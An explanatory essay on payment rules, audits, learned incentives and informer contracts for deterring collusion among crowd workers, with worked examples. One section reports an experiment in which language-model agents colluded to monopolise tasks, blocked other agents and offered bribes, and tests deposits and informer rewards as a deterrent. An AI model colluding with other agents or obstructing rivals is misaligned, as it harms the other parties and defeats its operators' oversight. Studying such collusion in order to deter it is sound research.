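Xu and colleagues note that a harsh enough penalty would let a requester audit very few tasks, but that most real applications can't use negative payments. Even where a platform could collect fines, for example from deposits, heavy penalties would make honest workers' pay much less predictable.

In the review job, *q*(*w* + *F*) must be 15 cents. If the requester audits only 1% of reviews, each failed audit must cost the worker $15. Someone who reads all 1,000 reviews at 7.5 cents each earns $75 and faces about ten audits. With exactly ten, an honest reader fails three on average and keeps $30, just enough to cover the effort, but has a 15% chance of failing at least five and ending up with nothing or in debt.

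Deterring sabotage takes far more auditing than deterring laziness. Suppose five colluders would gain $1 from getting a false label accepted. If audited, they would not get the dollar and would lose a total of 50 cents in pay and 5-cent fines. To deter them, the requester would have to audit about two-thirds of tasks, compared with 6% for a group that only wants to avoid the work.

Suppose experts misjudge 5% of serial numbers, whether the worker's answer is right or wrong. The necessary audit rate rises only from 30% to 33%, but one in 20 audited honest workers loses money unfairly. A second expert could recheck every answer the first rejects, and the requester could impose a penalty only if both experts reject it. If their mistakes are independent, wrongful penalties fall from one in 20 audits of honest workers to one in 400. The second check lets a few more cheats escape, but the gap between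 an audited cheat's chance of a penalty and an audited honest worker's stays at 90 percentage points, so the requester doesn't have to audit more tasks. When most workers are honest, few answers need a second check.

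## Can a platform learn when to cut pay and when to consult an expert?

The payment rules and audits described so far depend on numbers that requesters rarely know, such as how much effort a task takes. In the review job, if reading a review costs a worker 3 cents of effort, a requester who pays for plain matches must offer at least 37.5 cents a match. If reading costs 4 cents, the minimum rises to 50 cents, and workers offered 40 cents will guess. If it costs 2 cents, 25 cents is enough.

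A platform that runs many rounds of tasks could look for the right pay level by trial and error, but it can't see how accurate the answers are, so it doesn't know which level worked best. Workers may also notice the experiment and do poor work at low pay in the hope of a raise. A group can do this more convincingly than one person, because everyone's work gets worse together.

### Learning the price of effort

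In Liu and Chen's *Learning to Incentivize*, the platform asks workers what each task costs them, then draws a cut-off at random. Workers who reported a cost below the cut-off can earn a bonus for matching someone else's answer, while the rest get a bonus with a probability that doesn't depend on their answers. The platform calculates each worker's bonus from the costs other people reported, so exaggerating doesn't directly raise a worker's own bonus. But the method still pays for agreement, which gives workers a reason to collude. Liu and Chen acknowledge this, and expect collusion to be much harder to rule out when the same workers keep coming back.

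Liu and Chen (2016), in *Sequential Peer Prediction*, no longer ask about costs. The platform tries out different bonus levels and estimates accuracy from how often two workers agree. If they agree on a fraction *m* of tasks, and both are equally accurate and work independently, each is right with probability

½ + ½√(2*m* − 1).

Readers in the review job agree 58% of the time, from which the platform can correctly work out that their accuracy is 70%. The platform mostly offers the bonus that seems to give the best balance of accuracy and cost, but keeps testing the others. Over *T* rounds, its total shortfall compared with always offering the best bonus grows at most roughly as *T*^(3/4), so the average shortfall per round shrinks towards zero.

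The platform splits workers into two groups and uses each group's answers to set the other group's bonus, to stop workers from manipulating their own future pay. It scores answers with Dasgupta and Ghosh's rule, under which people who give the same answer to every task, the main kind of collusion the method resists, earn no bonus on average. According to an appendix, workers who alternate their answers by task number would still earn the highest possible score, so the method relies on random assignment and shuffling to prevent this.

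Liu and Chen also consider workers who agree to exaggerate their cost of effort by making no effort until the bonus is higher than they need. They prove that this plan is not an equilibrium, because anyone who happens to get an easy task does better by making the effort anyway. This suggests that strangers would not keep to the plan, but friends who can pay or punish each other might. Two friends in different groups could also raise each other's bonuses, since each group's answers determine the other's pay.

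### Scoring workers against an inferred answer

Hu, Liu and colleagues (2018), in *Inference Aided Reinforcement Learning for Incentive Mechanism Design in Crowdsourcing*, use all the workers' answers to infer the correct labels, then pay each worker according to how well their own answers fit. For each label, a worker gets

*a*(*s* − 0.5) + *b*,

where *s* is the estimated probability that the label is right, *b* is a fixed base payment and *a* sets how strongly pay depends on accuracy. A reinforcement learning program, which learns by trial which actions bring the most reward over time, chooses *a* at the start of each round.

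Honest effort is a worker's best choice if the others are honest and *a* exceeds the cost of effort divided by the gain in accuracy over guessing. In the review job, that threshold is 3/0.2 = 15 cents. At the threshold, with no base payment, readers would earn 3 cents a review on average, just enough to cover their effort. But the proof also requires enough accurate workers for the platform to infer the labels reliably. For 1,000 reviews and readers who are right 70% of the time, it requires 11 readers, not five.

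The inference also assumes that most workers report truthfully. If everyone gives the same answer to every task, the platform will rate them all as nearly perfect. Hu and colleagues therefore add an alarm that sets everyone's score to zero when this happens. At 15 cents, a zero score means that each worker owes 7.5 cents a label unless the base payment covers it. The alarm is easy to avoid. Its threshold is exactly the value the formula produces when all the answers are identical, so one different answer from one worker prevents it from triggering. A shared list that mixes positive and negative answers would avoid it too.

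The method did well in simulations without collusion. When workers gradually adjusted their effort to what had worked well before, the requester scored 15.7, compared with 11.7 under the best fixed value of *a*. But the program needed up to 100 runs to settle on a good policy. At 28 rounds a run and 100 tasks a round, that could mean up to 280,000 tasks, while the whole review job has 1,000.

### Adding an expert the platform can call

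A platform that relies only on workers' answers can't learn to overcome collusion among all of them, because it will keep learning from the wrong rewards. In *Incentivizing an Unknown Crowd*, Dong, Li and Wang (2021) give the learning program access to an oracle, a costly but reliable source of the truth such as a trusted expert or a set of tasks with known answers.

The platform tries to maximise its expected total, over all rounds, of

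*A* − η × (total pay),

where *A* is the accuracy of the final labels and η is the weight it puts on cost. It normally has to use an estimate of *A*, which Dong and colleagues calculate with the expectation-maximisation method. If it consults the oracle, it learns how much effort the workers really made, but the round costs (1 + α) times the workers' pay. In the experiments, the oracle reveals effort through the workers' true accuracy.

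Suppose a correct label in the review job is worth $1 to the requester, and five workers earn 5 cents each. These are the values of one review:

| What the workers do | Value the platform sees without the oracle | True value | True value after a 20% oracle surcharge |
|---|---|---|---|
| All five read | about 59 cents | 59 cents | 54 cents |
| All five answer "positive" | 75 cents | 25 cents | 20 cents |

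Without the oracle, collusion looks like the better outcome, so the program will learn to repeat whatever pay led to it. The oracle lets the program detect that the round went badly. But an oracle that measures accuracy, like an audit, can't detect people who copy one careful reader.

At the start of each round, the program sets each worker's pay for the next batch based on its latest estimate of that worker's accuracy. This is more flexible than the method of Hu and colleagues, which uses the same *a* for everyone. The program learns with a standard method, advantage actor-critic, in which the actor chooses the payments and the critic predicts how much reward will follow. When a choice earns more reward than the critic predicted, the actor becomes more likely to repeat it.

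Collusion may be too rare for the program to learn much from it as it happens. Dong and colleagues therefore store past rounds and replay them during training, choosing each with probability

(change in estimated accuracies) / (largest possible change).

If everyone's estimated accuracy jumps from 70% to 100% because they all start giving the same answers, the program is 30 times as likely to replay that round as one in which the estimates rose by one percentage point. The program is therefore more likely to replay rounds in which collusion starts suddenly. A group that colludes from the first round, or recruits one member at a time, may never produce such a jump.

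Dong and colleagues treat very low pay as a sign of uncertainty. When the program gives the lowest possible payment to more than a certain share of workers, the platform automatically consults the oracle as well. This makes the program simpler because it needs no separate action for consulting the oracle, but it means the platform can't check its suspicions before it cuts pay. It also can't cut most workers' pay without consulting the oracle.

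### What the experiments found

Dong and colleagues tested the method on four sets of labels that real people had produced, and simulated everything else about the workers. Each simulated worker had a different cost of effort, up to 10 units, and the platform could pay at most 11. Workers chose their effort by looking only one round ahead, and didn't always calculate exactly right. They colluded at fixed intervals, usually every 50 rounds. Most of the main tests lasted 600 rounds of ten tasks each, and the researchers ran each test five times.

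| Task | Answers | Workers | Items | Result when workers colluded |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Spotting blue birds in photos | 4,212 | 108 | 38 | Worked best with both the optional oracle and the selective replay |
| Deciding whether an Amazon review is about a book | 7,803 | 284 | 1,011 | Beat versions without the oracle or without the selective replay |
| Judging whether a film review is positive | 10,000 | 143 | 500 | Did about as well as consulting the oracle every round |
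| Sorting tweets about the weather into five categories | 6,000 | 110 | 330 | Worked best when the oracle was optional |

(The published figures for the bird photos can't all be right, because 108 workers and 38 photos could produce at most 4,104 answers. The total fits 39 workers and 108 photos, which also matches the 741 pairs of workers that Song and colleagues counted in their bird data.)

The film-review result is the most encouraging because it suggests a platform can get most of the benefit of an expert without paying for one every round. Raising the oracle's surcharge from 5% to 40% on the bird photos reduced performance only moderately. Varying the number of tasks per worker from 20 to 80 a round made little difference per task.

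How often workers colluded mattered much more. After comparing intervals of 10, 50 and 150 rounds on the bird photos, Dong and colleagues concluded that the method could handle collusion only every 150 rounds or less often, although they also describe it as robust to frequent collusion. An interval of 150 rounds means about five episodes in an 800-round test. They explain that with shorter gaps, the program has too little time to learn both how to motivate workers and how to stop them colluding. The Amazon test also used an interval of 150, but the film and weather tests used 50.

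In separate tests without collusion, the new method beat a version of Hu and colleagues' method. On the bird photos, it scored about 270 with ten tasks a round, compared with 200 for the older method, and almost 1,400 with 50 tasks, compared with between 500 and 600. On the Amazon reviews, the older method did not reach a positive average score. The new method won on the bird photos even without the oracle or the selective replay, so its advantage probably came from setting each worker's pay individually. These results are good evidence for flexible pay, but they don't show that either method handles colluders better.

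### Why the simulated colluders stopped

Dong and colleagues programmed the simulated workers to stop colluding only when every one of them received the lowest possible payment. The tests therefore show that the program can discover a remedy that always works, but not that cutting pay would stop real colluders.

In the review job, a pay cut on its own gives workers less reason to read. At 5 cents an answer, a worker who reads nets 2 cents, and a colluder who shares a guess with a group nets 5. If the platform cuts pay to 1 cent, the reader loses 2 cents and the colluder still gains 1. The cut can deter collusion only if workers fear it and expect good work to prevent it. The simulated workers looked only one round ahead, so they couldn't have been responding to such a threat.

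Suppose that real workers do look ahead and that the platform always notices collusion. Each member gains 3 cents a review from one round of sharing a guess. When the platform cuts pay to 1 cent, they are only 1 cent a review worse off each round than if they worked honestly at full pay, because they can go on guessing. The cut must therefore last more than three rounds to outweigh one round of collusion, and the platform will get worthless labels throughout.

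Honest workers also earn less when the platform cuts pay. In rounds of 100 reviews, someone who would have netted $8 over four rounds gets $4 by guessing instead, or loses $8 by continuing to read. Setting pay individually should let the platform spare workers it has no reason to suspect, but in the simulation, collusion continues unless everyone's pay falls. Learning to tell colluders from honest workers would therefore not have helped the program.

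The assumed price of the oracle is also too low. The surcharge is a percentage of workers' pay, and the platform consults the oracle when it has cut most of that pay to the minimum. If all five workers on a review get 1 cent, a 40% surcharge comes to 2 cents, and an expert would probably not read a review for that. A fee of 20 cents would be a 400% surcharge, ten times the highest that Dong and colleagues tested. Reusable gold questions would fit the model better.

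Dong and colleagues define a standard for groups, which requires every group to earn more in total when its members make more effort. They don't prove that their method meets it, but argue that successful collusion would cause a large drop in the platform's score, and that a score that levels off suggests the workers are close to a Nash equilibrium. Neither argument is strong. With a correct label valued at $1, the value of a review falls only from about 59 cents to 53 if one of the five readers in the review job copies another, which a requester could easily miss. We would also expect a steady score from a group that colludes all the time.

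### Newer methods that learn what to pay

More recent work has mostly looked at how to learn pay for individuals. *How Humans Help LLMs* (2025) simulates a platform where people compare AI answers to help train language models. The platform pays a bonus to annotators whose consistency on 100 repeated items reaches a threshold. The best available combination was a bonus of 0.15 and a threshold of 85%. A learning program that balanced trying new combinations against using the best one so far reached 99.6% of the requester's best possible result. A simpler program that tried each combination once and then kept the one that looked best reached 88.6%.

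Measuring consistency is an inexpensive way to tune a bonus, but it is a poor defence against collusion, because annotators who all agreed to choose the longer answer would be perfectly consistent without judging the answers.

*Truthful Online Preference Aggregation for LLM Fine-Tuning in Mobile Crowdsourcing* (2026) adjusts the weight of each worker's opinion from one round to the next. Its standard for honesty is that each worker should gain more long-term influence or pay by telling the truth than by misreporting. This standard is useful when workers want to influence the model as well as get paid, but it doesn't address what a group can gain by acting together.

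*A Semi-supervised Sensing Rate Learning based CMAB Scheme to Combat COVID-19* (2023) describes an approach closer to using an oracle, in which a platform recruits highly trustworthy workers alongside ordinary ones and updates its estimates of everyone's reliability as data come in. Trusted workers could be cheaper than experts, but a platform that chose them for having agreed with others in the past might trust the colluders.

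### A floor that punishes and a floor that protects

The lowest payment in Dong and colleagues' method is a penalty, whereas campaigners for better pay usually use "payment floor" to mean a minimum that workers can count on. *Responsible Research with Crowds* argues that researchers should pay crowd workers at least the minimum wage.

The two kinds of floor conflict because a guaranteed minimum limits how far a platform can cut pay. If the guaranteed minimum in the review job is 2 cents, a worker whose pay has been cut can guess and net as much as a worker who reads the reviews for full pay, so the threat of a pay cut no longer gives workers a reason to read. The platform can restore that reason by raising full pay. For example, moving from a range of 1 to 5 cents to a range of 2 to 6 cents keeps the gap at 4 cents and adds $50 to the cost of the job when everyone earns full pay.

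A guaranteed minimum might reduce cheating if workers cheat because they feel exploited or fear unfair rejection. Ho, Suri and colleagues (2015) ran the closest test in *Incentivizing High Quality Crowdwork*. They paid 1,000 Mechanical Turk workers 50 cents each to proofread an article containing 20 planted spelling mistakes. They told some workers that finding at least one mistake would guarantee payment. The others got no such promise and could reasonably worry about rejection.

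Guaranteeing pay slightly reduced the quality of the work. Workers with guaranteed pay found 1.5 fewer mistakes on average when there was no bonus, and 1.3 fewer when everyone got an extra $1. When the extra $1 went only to people who found at least 75% of the mistakes that other workers had found, the guarantee made no significant difference. A requester may therefore be able to guarantee basic pay without losing quality if good work earns a large enough bonus. But that bonus depended on other workers' answers, so it could encourage workers to collude, and Ho and colleagues didn't measure collusion.

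*Asymmetric Information in Wage Contracts* (Herbst, 2025) also found a drawback to guaranteed pay. In an online experiment, data-entry workers chose between a fixed wage and payment for each piece of work. People worked less hard when their pay didn't depend on how much they did, a problem known as moral hazard.

The evidence on higher pay is mixed. In the proofreading experiment, workers without a guarantee found 1.3 more mistakes when everyone received the extra dollar. Medical Xpress' *Rationalizations by low-paid microworkers raise questions of ethics, rigor* (2018) describes a Penn State study in which lower-paid Mechanical Turk workers were more likely to reduce their effort. But Auer, Behrend and colleagues (2021), in *Pay for performance, satisfaction and retention in longitudinal crowdsourced research*, found that pay had no substantial effect on the performance of 359 Mechanical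 Turk workers over time. Pay did affect how fair they thought the arrangement was and whether they stayed. A platform that cuts everyone's pay to stop a few colluders could therefore drive away honest workers, whose independent answers it needs.

None of these experiments measured collusion, so they don't show whether a guaranteed minimum would make it more or less common. The argument for a minimum is that it is fairer to workers, and a requester who adopts one still needs another way to make honest work pay better than cheating.

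## Can contracts turn group members against each other?

Workers who can pay one another will collude whenever it raises their combined profit. A requester can try to set terms under which collusion never raises that profit, or offer one member more for betraying the group than for staying loyal.

### When a good worker hands over the job

*A Misreport- and Collusion-Proof Crowdsourcing Mechanism without Quality Verification* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2020) presents a mechanism meant to limit the combined profit without checking any work. In the basic model, a requester hires two workers and pays them according to the quality they claim. Each worker's quality is fixed, and is *H* (good) with probability *p* and *L* (poor) otherwise.

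A worker who claims quality *x* and gets *n* tasks earns *nx* + *t*, where *t* is extra pay. The work takes effort equal to *f*(*n*) times the worker's real quality, so better work takes more effort. The requester sets *n*₁ and *t*₁ for when both workers claim to be good, *n*₂ and *t*₂ for when only one does, and *n*₃ and *t*₃ for when neither does.

Workers will take part only if they expect at least to break even. For a good worker, this means

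*p*[*n*₁*H* + *t*₁ − *f*(*n*₁)*H*] + (1 − *p*)[*n*₂*H* + *t*₂ − *f*(*n*₂)*H*] ≥ 0.

The two brackets give the worker's profit when the other worker is good and when the other is poor. For honesty to pay, the left side must also be at least as large as what a good worker would get by claiming to be poor:

*p*[*n*₂*L* + *t*₂ − *f*(*n*₂)*H*] + (1 − *p*)[*n*₃*L* + *t*₃ − *f*(*n*₃)*H*].

Poor workers have matching conditions. Li and colleagues give an example in which good workers would pretend to be poor. Good work has quality 9, poor work has quality 1, and the requester only tries to stop poor workers from lying. If 20% of workers are good, an honest poor worker nets about 96 units and an honest good worker almost nothing, but a good worker who claimed to be poor would net about 27.

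Collusion in this model means subcontracting. When one worker is good and the other poor, the good worker can secretly pass *k* tasks to the poor one, and the requester still pays for good work. The pair's total pay stays the same, so pay drops out of the collusion-proof condition and only effort remains:

*f*(*n*₂)*H* + *f*(*n*₂)*L* ≤ *f*(*n*₂ − *k*)*H* + *f*(*n*₂ + *k*)*L*.

The requester can therefore deter the pair only by giving both workers so much to do that taking on more would be exhausting. In the simulations, *f*(*n*) = 2ⁿ − 1, so each extra task takes twice as much effort as the one before. Li and colleagues assume that colluders would do best to hand over all the good worker's tasks, and they check only that case. With qualities of 9 and 1, deterring this handover requires giving each worker at least four tasks.

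The assumption is wrong, because the pair can hand over only some of the tasks:

| Tasks handed over | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pair's total effort | 150 | 94 | 90 | 136 | 255 |

Handing over two tasks saves 60 units of effort, so the rule doesn't prevent collusion. With this effort formula, the pair would gain by moving just one task, however many tasks there are, unless good work is at most twice as good as poor work. If every task takes the same effort, as in the review job, moving work to the worker who can do it with less effort always benefits the pair.

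Even this incomplete protection reduces the surplus from the work. Under the formulas in the simulations, three tasks each would produce work worth 90 units for 70 units of effort, while four would produce 160 for 150. Requiring the fourth task halves the surplus from 20 to 10, before any extra pay for honesty. The requester also did worse in the simulations when good workers improved and poor ones didn't, because lying and subcontracting became more tempting. Hiring more workers could make the requester worse off for the same reason.

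### Drivers who undercut each other

Taxi drivers who carry sensors to collect data on traffic or air quality can easily agree over the radio to ask for more money. In *An Incentive Mechanism for Crowd Sensing with Colluding Agents*, Xu, Mao and colleagues (2018) propose a payment rule meant to withstand any such agreement.

Each driver has a lowest acceptable payment and bids in every round. The requester divides the remaining budget evenly among the remaining rounds. It offers the lowest bid so far or that round's full share, whichever is less, to as many drivers as the share can cover. Drivers with lower bids get offers first, and a fixed list settles ties.

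Suppose three drivers would each accept $10, and the requester has $40 for two rounds. If they all bid $10, the first two drivers on the list earn $10 each per round. If they all agree to bid $20, only the first driver gets work, at $20 a round. The second driver earns nothing and can win work again by bidding $10, which breaks the agreement. Spreading the budget over the rounds also stops drivers from refusing early offers in the hope of sharing a larger sum later.

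Xu and colleagues prove that the rule is optimal if all drivers have the same lowest acceptable payment. Honest bidding is then a "perfect cooperative equilibrium", which means no driver could earn more by choosing another bid and letting the others settle into a Nash equilibrium in response. The requester gets as much data as if it had known the drivers' minimums from the start. They also prove that no payment rule can guarantee such an equilibrium if the minimums differ.

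The proof compares each driver's earnings and leaves out side payments. In the example, the drivers receive $40 in total whether they collude or not, but collusion cuts the number of jobs from four to two. If the first driver gave the second $20, everyone would earn as much as under honest bidding, for half the work. Xu and colleagues ignore the drivers' effort because collecting the data takes only a few taps on a phone. Reading reviews takes more effort, so holding a group's pay constant would not be enough to deter collusion.

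In a simulation with five drivers whose minimums ranged from 20 to 100, the rule collected 83% of the maximum possible data, while an older rule that assumed no collusion collected 47%. With 50 simulated drivers whose minimums came from real ride-hailing prices, the two rules collected 96% and 63%.

Workers can also rig their bids when a platform auctions its tasks. *Collusion-Resistant Worker Recruitment in Crowdsourcing Systems* (Xiao, Jin and colleagues, 2020) gives an example in which one colluder bids high to lose on purpose, which raises the payment to each of the two winners from 20 to 59. Xiao and colleagues cite proofs that, without assumptions about the auction, no fully collusion-resistant design can come close to goals such as the lowest cost. Their own design therefore resists collusion by groups up to a set size, with a chosen probability rather than with certainty.

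### Paying a colluder to inform

The alternative is to make betrayal pay. Dong, Wang and colleagues (2017), in *Betrayal, Distrust, and Rationality*, designed contracts for a client who pays two cloud-computing companies to run the same calculation and compares the results. The companies could agree on a false result and skip the work. (This Dong is not the designer of the learning platform with an oracle.)

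The same contracts could apply to two workers on the serial-number job, which pays 5 cents an answer and takes effort worth 3 cents. Suppose each worker puts down a 30-cent deposit. If their answers match, the requester pays both and returns the deposits. If the answers differ, a trusted judge redoes the task for 20 cents. A worker who was wrong loses the deposit, which pays the judge's fee, with the rest going to the worker who was right.

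If one worker does the task, the other nets 2 cents by doing it too and loses 30 by submitting a false answer. If one worker submits the agreed false answer, the other nets 5 cents by going along with it but 12 by doing the task. Honest work is therefore better either way, as long as the deposit exceeds the cost of effort plus the judge's fee, which total 23 cents here.

Colluders can counter this with a contract of their own. The ringleader offers the other worker a 1-cent bribe, and each stakes 45 cents on submitting the false answer. The other worker now nets 6 cents by keeping the agreement and loses 33 cents by breaking it.

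Dong and colleagues respond with an informer's contract. The follower reports the plot before joining it, then submits the false answer as agreed, which protects the 45-cent stake. But the follower also does the task and privately gives the requester the right answer. The requester calls in the judge, who finds both original answers wrong. The ringleader loses the deposit, and the requester covers the follower's loss and adds a reward.

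| What happens | Ringleader nets | Follower nets | Together |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both do the task | 2 cents | 2 cents | 4 cents |
| Both submit the false answer and nobody reports it | 4 cents | 6 cents | 10 cents |
| The follower breaks the agreement and does the task | 15 cents | −33 cents | −18 cents |
| The follower submits the false answer and reports the plot | −31 cents | 13 cents | −18 cents |

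A follower who joins the plot does best by reporting it. A ringleader who expects this would lose 31 cents by proposing collusion but gain 2 cents from honest work, so nobody proposes it. Dong and colleagues prove that honesty is the only outcome if both sides act in their own interest and correctly work out which choice is best for them. If someone reports a plot, the requester collects 60 cents in deposits and pays out 65, so a correct answer still costs the usual 5 cents.

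Only the worker who signs the colluders' contract second can report safely. Informers must deposit 20 cents for the judge, which they lose if the judge finds that nobody cheated. A worker who reported before the other was committed could lose the deposit if the other then did the task.

Dong and colleagues ran the contracts on Ethereum, a blockchain on which programs can hold money and release it automatically. The basic contract cost about $0.65 without a dispute, and the informer's contract cost another $0.53. These prices are low for cloud computing, but for two serial numbers, the basic contract alone would cost more than six times the workers' pay. A requester would therefore have to cover a large batch with each contract or let the platform hold the deposits.

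The contracts also assume that each task has one right answer and that honest workers always find it. In the review job, two honest readers disagree 42% of the time, and each disagreement would cost one of them the deposit. With the same payments, an honest reader would lose about 3 cents a review on average, after counting the effort.

Like audits, the contracts don't deter workers from copying a correct answer. A worker who truthfully reported the copying would lose 20 cents, because the judge would find nothing wrong.

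### An experiment with AI agents

We have no test of informer rewards on crowd workers, but Liu, Chen and colleagues (2026) tried a similar scheme on AI agents in *Breaking the Secret*. Ten agents, controlled by language models from the Gemini, ChatGPT and DeepSeek families, chose tasks from a shared pool over 1,000 time steps. Agents earned 100 units for each task they completed. Two to five of the agents formed a group that could monopolise tasks or physically block the others.

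Every agent put down a deposit. The first colluder to make a valid report received the other members' deposits, so a reporter in a group of five would collect four. Reporters also put down a second deposit, which they lost if the report proved false. A cryptographic signature showed that the report came from one of the agents but did not reveal which one.

With no deposit, all the agents colluded. When the models were set to give their most predictable responses, a deposit of 1,000 reduced Gemini's collusion rate to zero, while DeepSeek needed 2,000. At the most random setting tested, bringing all three models' collusion rates close to zero took a deposit of between 3,000 and 4,000.

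Liu and colleagues then removed one part at a time:

- **Anonymity:** with a deposit of 1,000, DeepSeek's collusion rate rose from 63% to 85%.
- **The reward for reporting:** with a deposit of 500, ChatGPT's rate rose from 53% to 67%. DeepSeek's rate fell at first as deposits grew, but climbed back to 53% at a deposit of 4,000.
- **The deposit:** all three models colluded 100% of the time.

These results suggest that the deposit accounted for most of the effect, though the reward and anonymity helped. The researchers recommend a deposit of at least 2,000, which equals the pay for 20 tasks. Their formula for a deposit guaranteed to deter collusion gives a much larger amount, half the number of tasks times the profit on a task done honestly. If the agents' work costs them nothing, that comes to 50,000, about seven times what an honest agent earned in a whole run.

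A separate set of simulations measured the harm from collusion. Two agents who blocked the others reduced the share of completed tasks from 70.5% to 62.3%, and the reporting scheme brought it back to 70.5%. But the researchers had assigned one member of each group to report, so the simulations didn't test whether anyone would choose to do so.

They also tested the scheme on two robot arms competing for blocks and a robot car that could get in their way. Without the scheme, one arm offered the car a share of its profits to block the other arm, and the car invited the arms to bid against each other. With the scheme, the agents refused to collude, and some offered to inform.

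The agents were weighing payments described in a prompt, with no real income or friendships at stake, so their collusion rates are very weak evidence of how often people would inform on one another.

### Who can put down a deposit?

Dong and colleagues acknowledge that even a cloud company would need a lot of cash to cover deposits on many contracts at once. The problem is much worse for crowd workers. If the deposit were 30 cents a task, returned only at the end, a worker copying 1,000 serial numbers would have to put down $300 to earn $50. Many data workers already struggle to pay their bills, so the scheme would shut out honest people who couldn't afford the deposits.

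A platform could hold back earnings instead of asking workers for deposits, but new workers have no earnings yet, and everyone else would wait longer for their pay. Workers would also have to trust the requester. Dong and colleagues assume an honest client, though their basic contract pays the workers automatically if the client does nothing by the deadline. After years of complaints about unfair rejections, crowd workers might reasonably hesitate to hand over their own money.

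The requester can't drop the deposits and pay for the reward itself, because two friends could then profit by staging a plot and reporting it. In the serial-number example, an informer would have to end up with more than the 6 cents available for staying quiet. The ringleader would lose the 5-cent wage and pay the 1-cent bribe, but the pair would still have more than 5 cents between them, compared with 4 for honest work. With the deposits in place, the same trick costs them 18 cents.

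### Friends, partners and sybils

The informer's reward works only if each colluder cares just about their own money. Poonam and Sanjay, the married couple who shared tasks on UHRS, would consider their combined payoff, shown in the last column of the payoff table. Together they would get 10 cents by keeping quiet and lose 18 if one reported the other. The same goes for one person with two accounts. The requester would still need random audits, with the deposits serving as fines.

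Strangers can also come to trust each other if they keep working together. Reporting earns the follower 7 cents more than staying quiet, but it probably ends the partnership. If two colluders take turns as ringleader, each averages 5 cents a task, 3 more than from honest work. The extra earnings from three more tasks together then exceed the reward for reporting. With a $3 deposit, that takes 93 tasks, still a small part of a 1,000-task job. The reward becomes tempting again if the colluders know which task will be their last. Dong and colleagues leave repeated dealings to future work.

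Colluders can also punish informers outside the contract, for example by shutting them out of a forum or a circle of friends. Liu and colleagues rely on anonymity to prevent this. They calculate that someone guessing the informer among ten agents would have a 10% chance of being right. This assumes all ten are equally likely to have informed, but normally only members of the group would know enough to report the collusion. Each member of a group of five therefore has only four others to suspect, and in a group of two the accused knows who informed.

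### Deciding whether a report is true

Someone has to check reports, or workers could collect rewards by accusing honest people. In the informer's contract, a false report about two honest workers turns the reporter's 2-cent profit into an 18-cent loss. In the simulations with AI agents, false accusers ended with about 6,000 units, compared with 7,000 for honest agents, because they lost their 1,000-unit reporting deposits.

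Both schemes depend on a judge who rarely makes mistakes. Dong and colleagues' judge only has to redo a calculation, while the system manager in the AI experiment has to watch whether the accused agents later behave as the informer described. Liu and colleagues assume that the manager is honest and will seldom find an innocent agent guilty.

An expert can tell that two answers about a product review are wrong, but not why. Two honest readers make the same mistake on 9% of reviews, and their answers then look the same as those of two workers who colluded. Private messages would be better evidence of collusion, but the platform would have to decide whether they were genuine, and workers might start saving one another's conversations in case they became valuable.

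These contracts would work better for a requester who hires two labelling companies than for one who hires two people. Companies can more easily afford deposits, and a large job would justify the cost of a judge. But the companies have to be independent of each other, unlike the survey firms Op4G and Slice, whose executives took part in the same fraud. A large enough reward might have persuaded an insider to expose that fraud sooner.

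## What happens when workers share an AI model instead of a plan?

Workers who separately use the same AI model have no plot for an informer to report. Suppose the five workers labeling each product review paste the review into the same chatbot and submit the label it gives. Their answers match almost every time, even though none of them knows what the others are doing.

Sharing an AI model affects the requester much as collusion does. The workers skip most of the reading and agree far more often than honest readers do, and the requester pays for five judgments but gets one. Comparing answers across tasks doesn't help, because a chatbot's label varies from review to review, as do the shared cues that defeat Correlated Agreement.

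Workers who happen to use the same AI model haven't coordinated, so this isn't collusion in the sense used so far. They don't need side payments and have no partners to betray. Remedies that split up a group don't work here because there is no group. Assigning tasks at random keeps friends apart, but any two strangers may use the same chatbot.

Gold questions catch workers who share answers only when those answers are wrong. Workers who copy a model that is right 90% of the time would almost never fail the 20-question test that nearly one in four honest readers fails.

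Some requesters create the problem themselves by showing workers a model's suggestions. In an experiment with 410 crowd workers, *Just Put a Human in the Loop?* (2025) found that workers who saw suggested labels shifted their own labels towards them.

### Different models make similar mistakes

Workers who use different chatbots can still submit the same wrong answers, because chatbots tend to make similar mistakes. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared 71 models on 14,042 multiple-choice questions. When two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time on average, compared with 33% if they had picked at random from the three wrong answers. More accurate models had more similar errors, even when different companies had built them.

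Polling several models therefore helps less than we might expect. *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) tested 15 models on legal questions, and those that got a question wrong chose the same wrong option 87% of the time. At least one model was right on 98.4% of questions, but a majority vote of all 15 was right on only 84.3%, compared with 90.5% for the best single model.

In the review job, two wrong labels on the same review are always identical, so the models' errors match whenever they mislabel the same reviews. As a rough comparison from forecasting, *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) reports an average correlation of 0.77 between the errors of models from three companies, compared with 0.1 to 0.3 among human forecasters.

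### How many workers use a model?

The best-known estimate of how many crowd workers use language models comes from *Artificial Artificial Artificial Intelligence* (Veselovsky, Horta Ribeiro and West, 2023). The researchers paid Mechanical Turk workers to summarise research abstracts, recorded their keystrokes and used a classifier to spot machine-written text. They estimated that 33% to 46% of the workers had used a language model. Chatbots are good at summarising, and the researchers said it was unclear whether the result applied to other tasks.

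Newer measurements mostly cover Prolific, where many academic researchers now recruit. *Chatbots Are Undermining Crowdsourced Research in the Behavioral Sciences* looked for pasted text and for answers too long for the number of keys pressed. In *A Penny for Your Prompts*, Xu and Malkin (2026) ran a five-minute survey about drones on two platforms and flagged people who copied the questions and pasted in answers, or who admitted using AI. As described earlier, Guntuku and colleagues matched donated ChatGPT histories with submission records.

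| Measurement | Platform and period | People | Estimated use of AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| *Chatbots Are Undermining Crowdsourced Research in the Behavioral Sciences* | Prolific, May–July 2025 | 928 | About 9% of people, including other outsourced answers |
| Xu and Malkin | Prolific, July–August 2025 | 50 | 8% of people |
| Xu and Malkin | Mechanical Turk, July–August 2025 | 49 | 83.7% of people |
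| Guntuku and colleagues | Prolific, December 2022–February 2026 | 408 | 1% of submissions |

The Mechanical Turk figure comes from only 49 people on a platform that has since closed. About 41% of them had closely related internet addresses, while nobody on Prolific did, so a few operators with many accounts may have supplied much of the sample. Xu and Malkin also could not confirm that any particular answer came from a model.

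Guntuku and colleagues found that 5% of the Prolific workers in their sample made 64% of the AI-assisted submissions, and that the rate of assisted submissions hadn't risen in over three years. The true rate could be higher, because three-quarters of the workers also used other AI services that the histories didn't cover. The rate across Prolific as a whole could be lower, because everyone in the sample used ChatGPT at least weekly.

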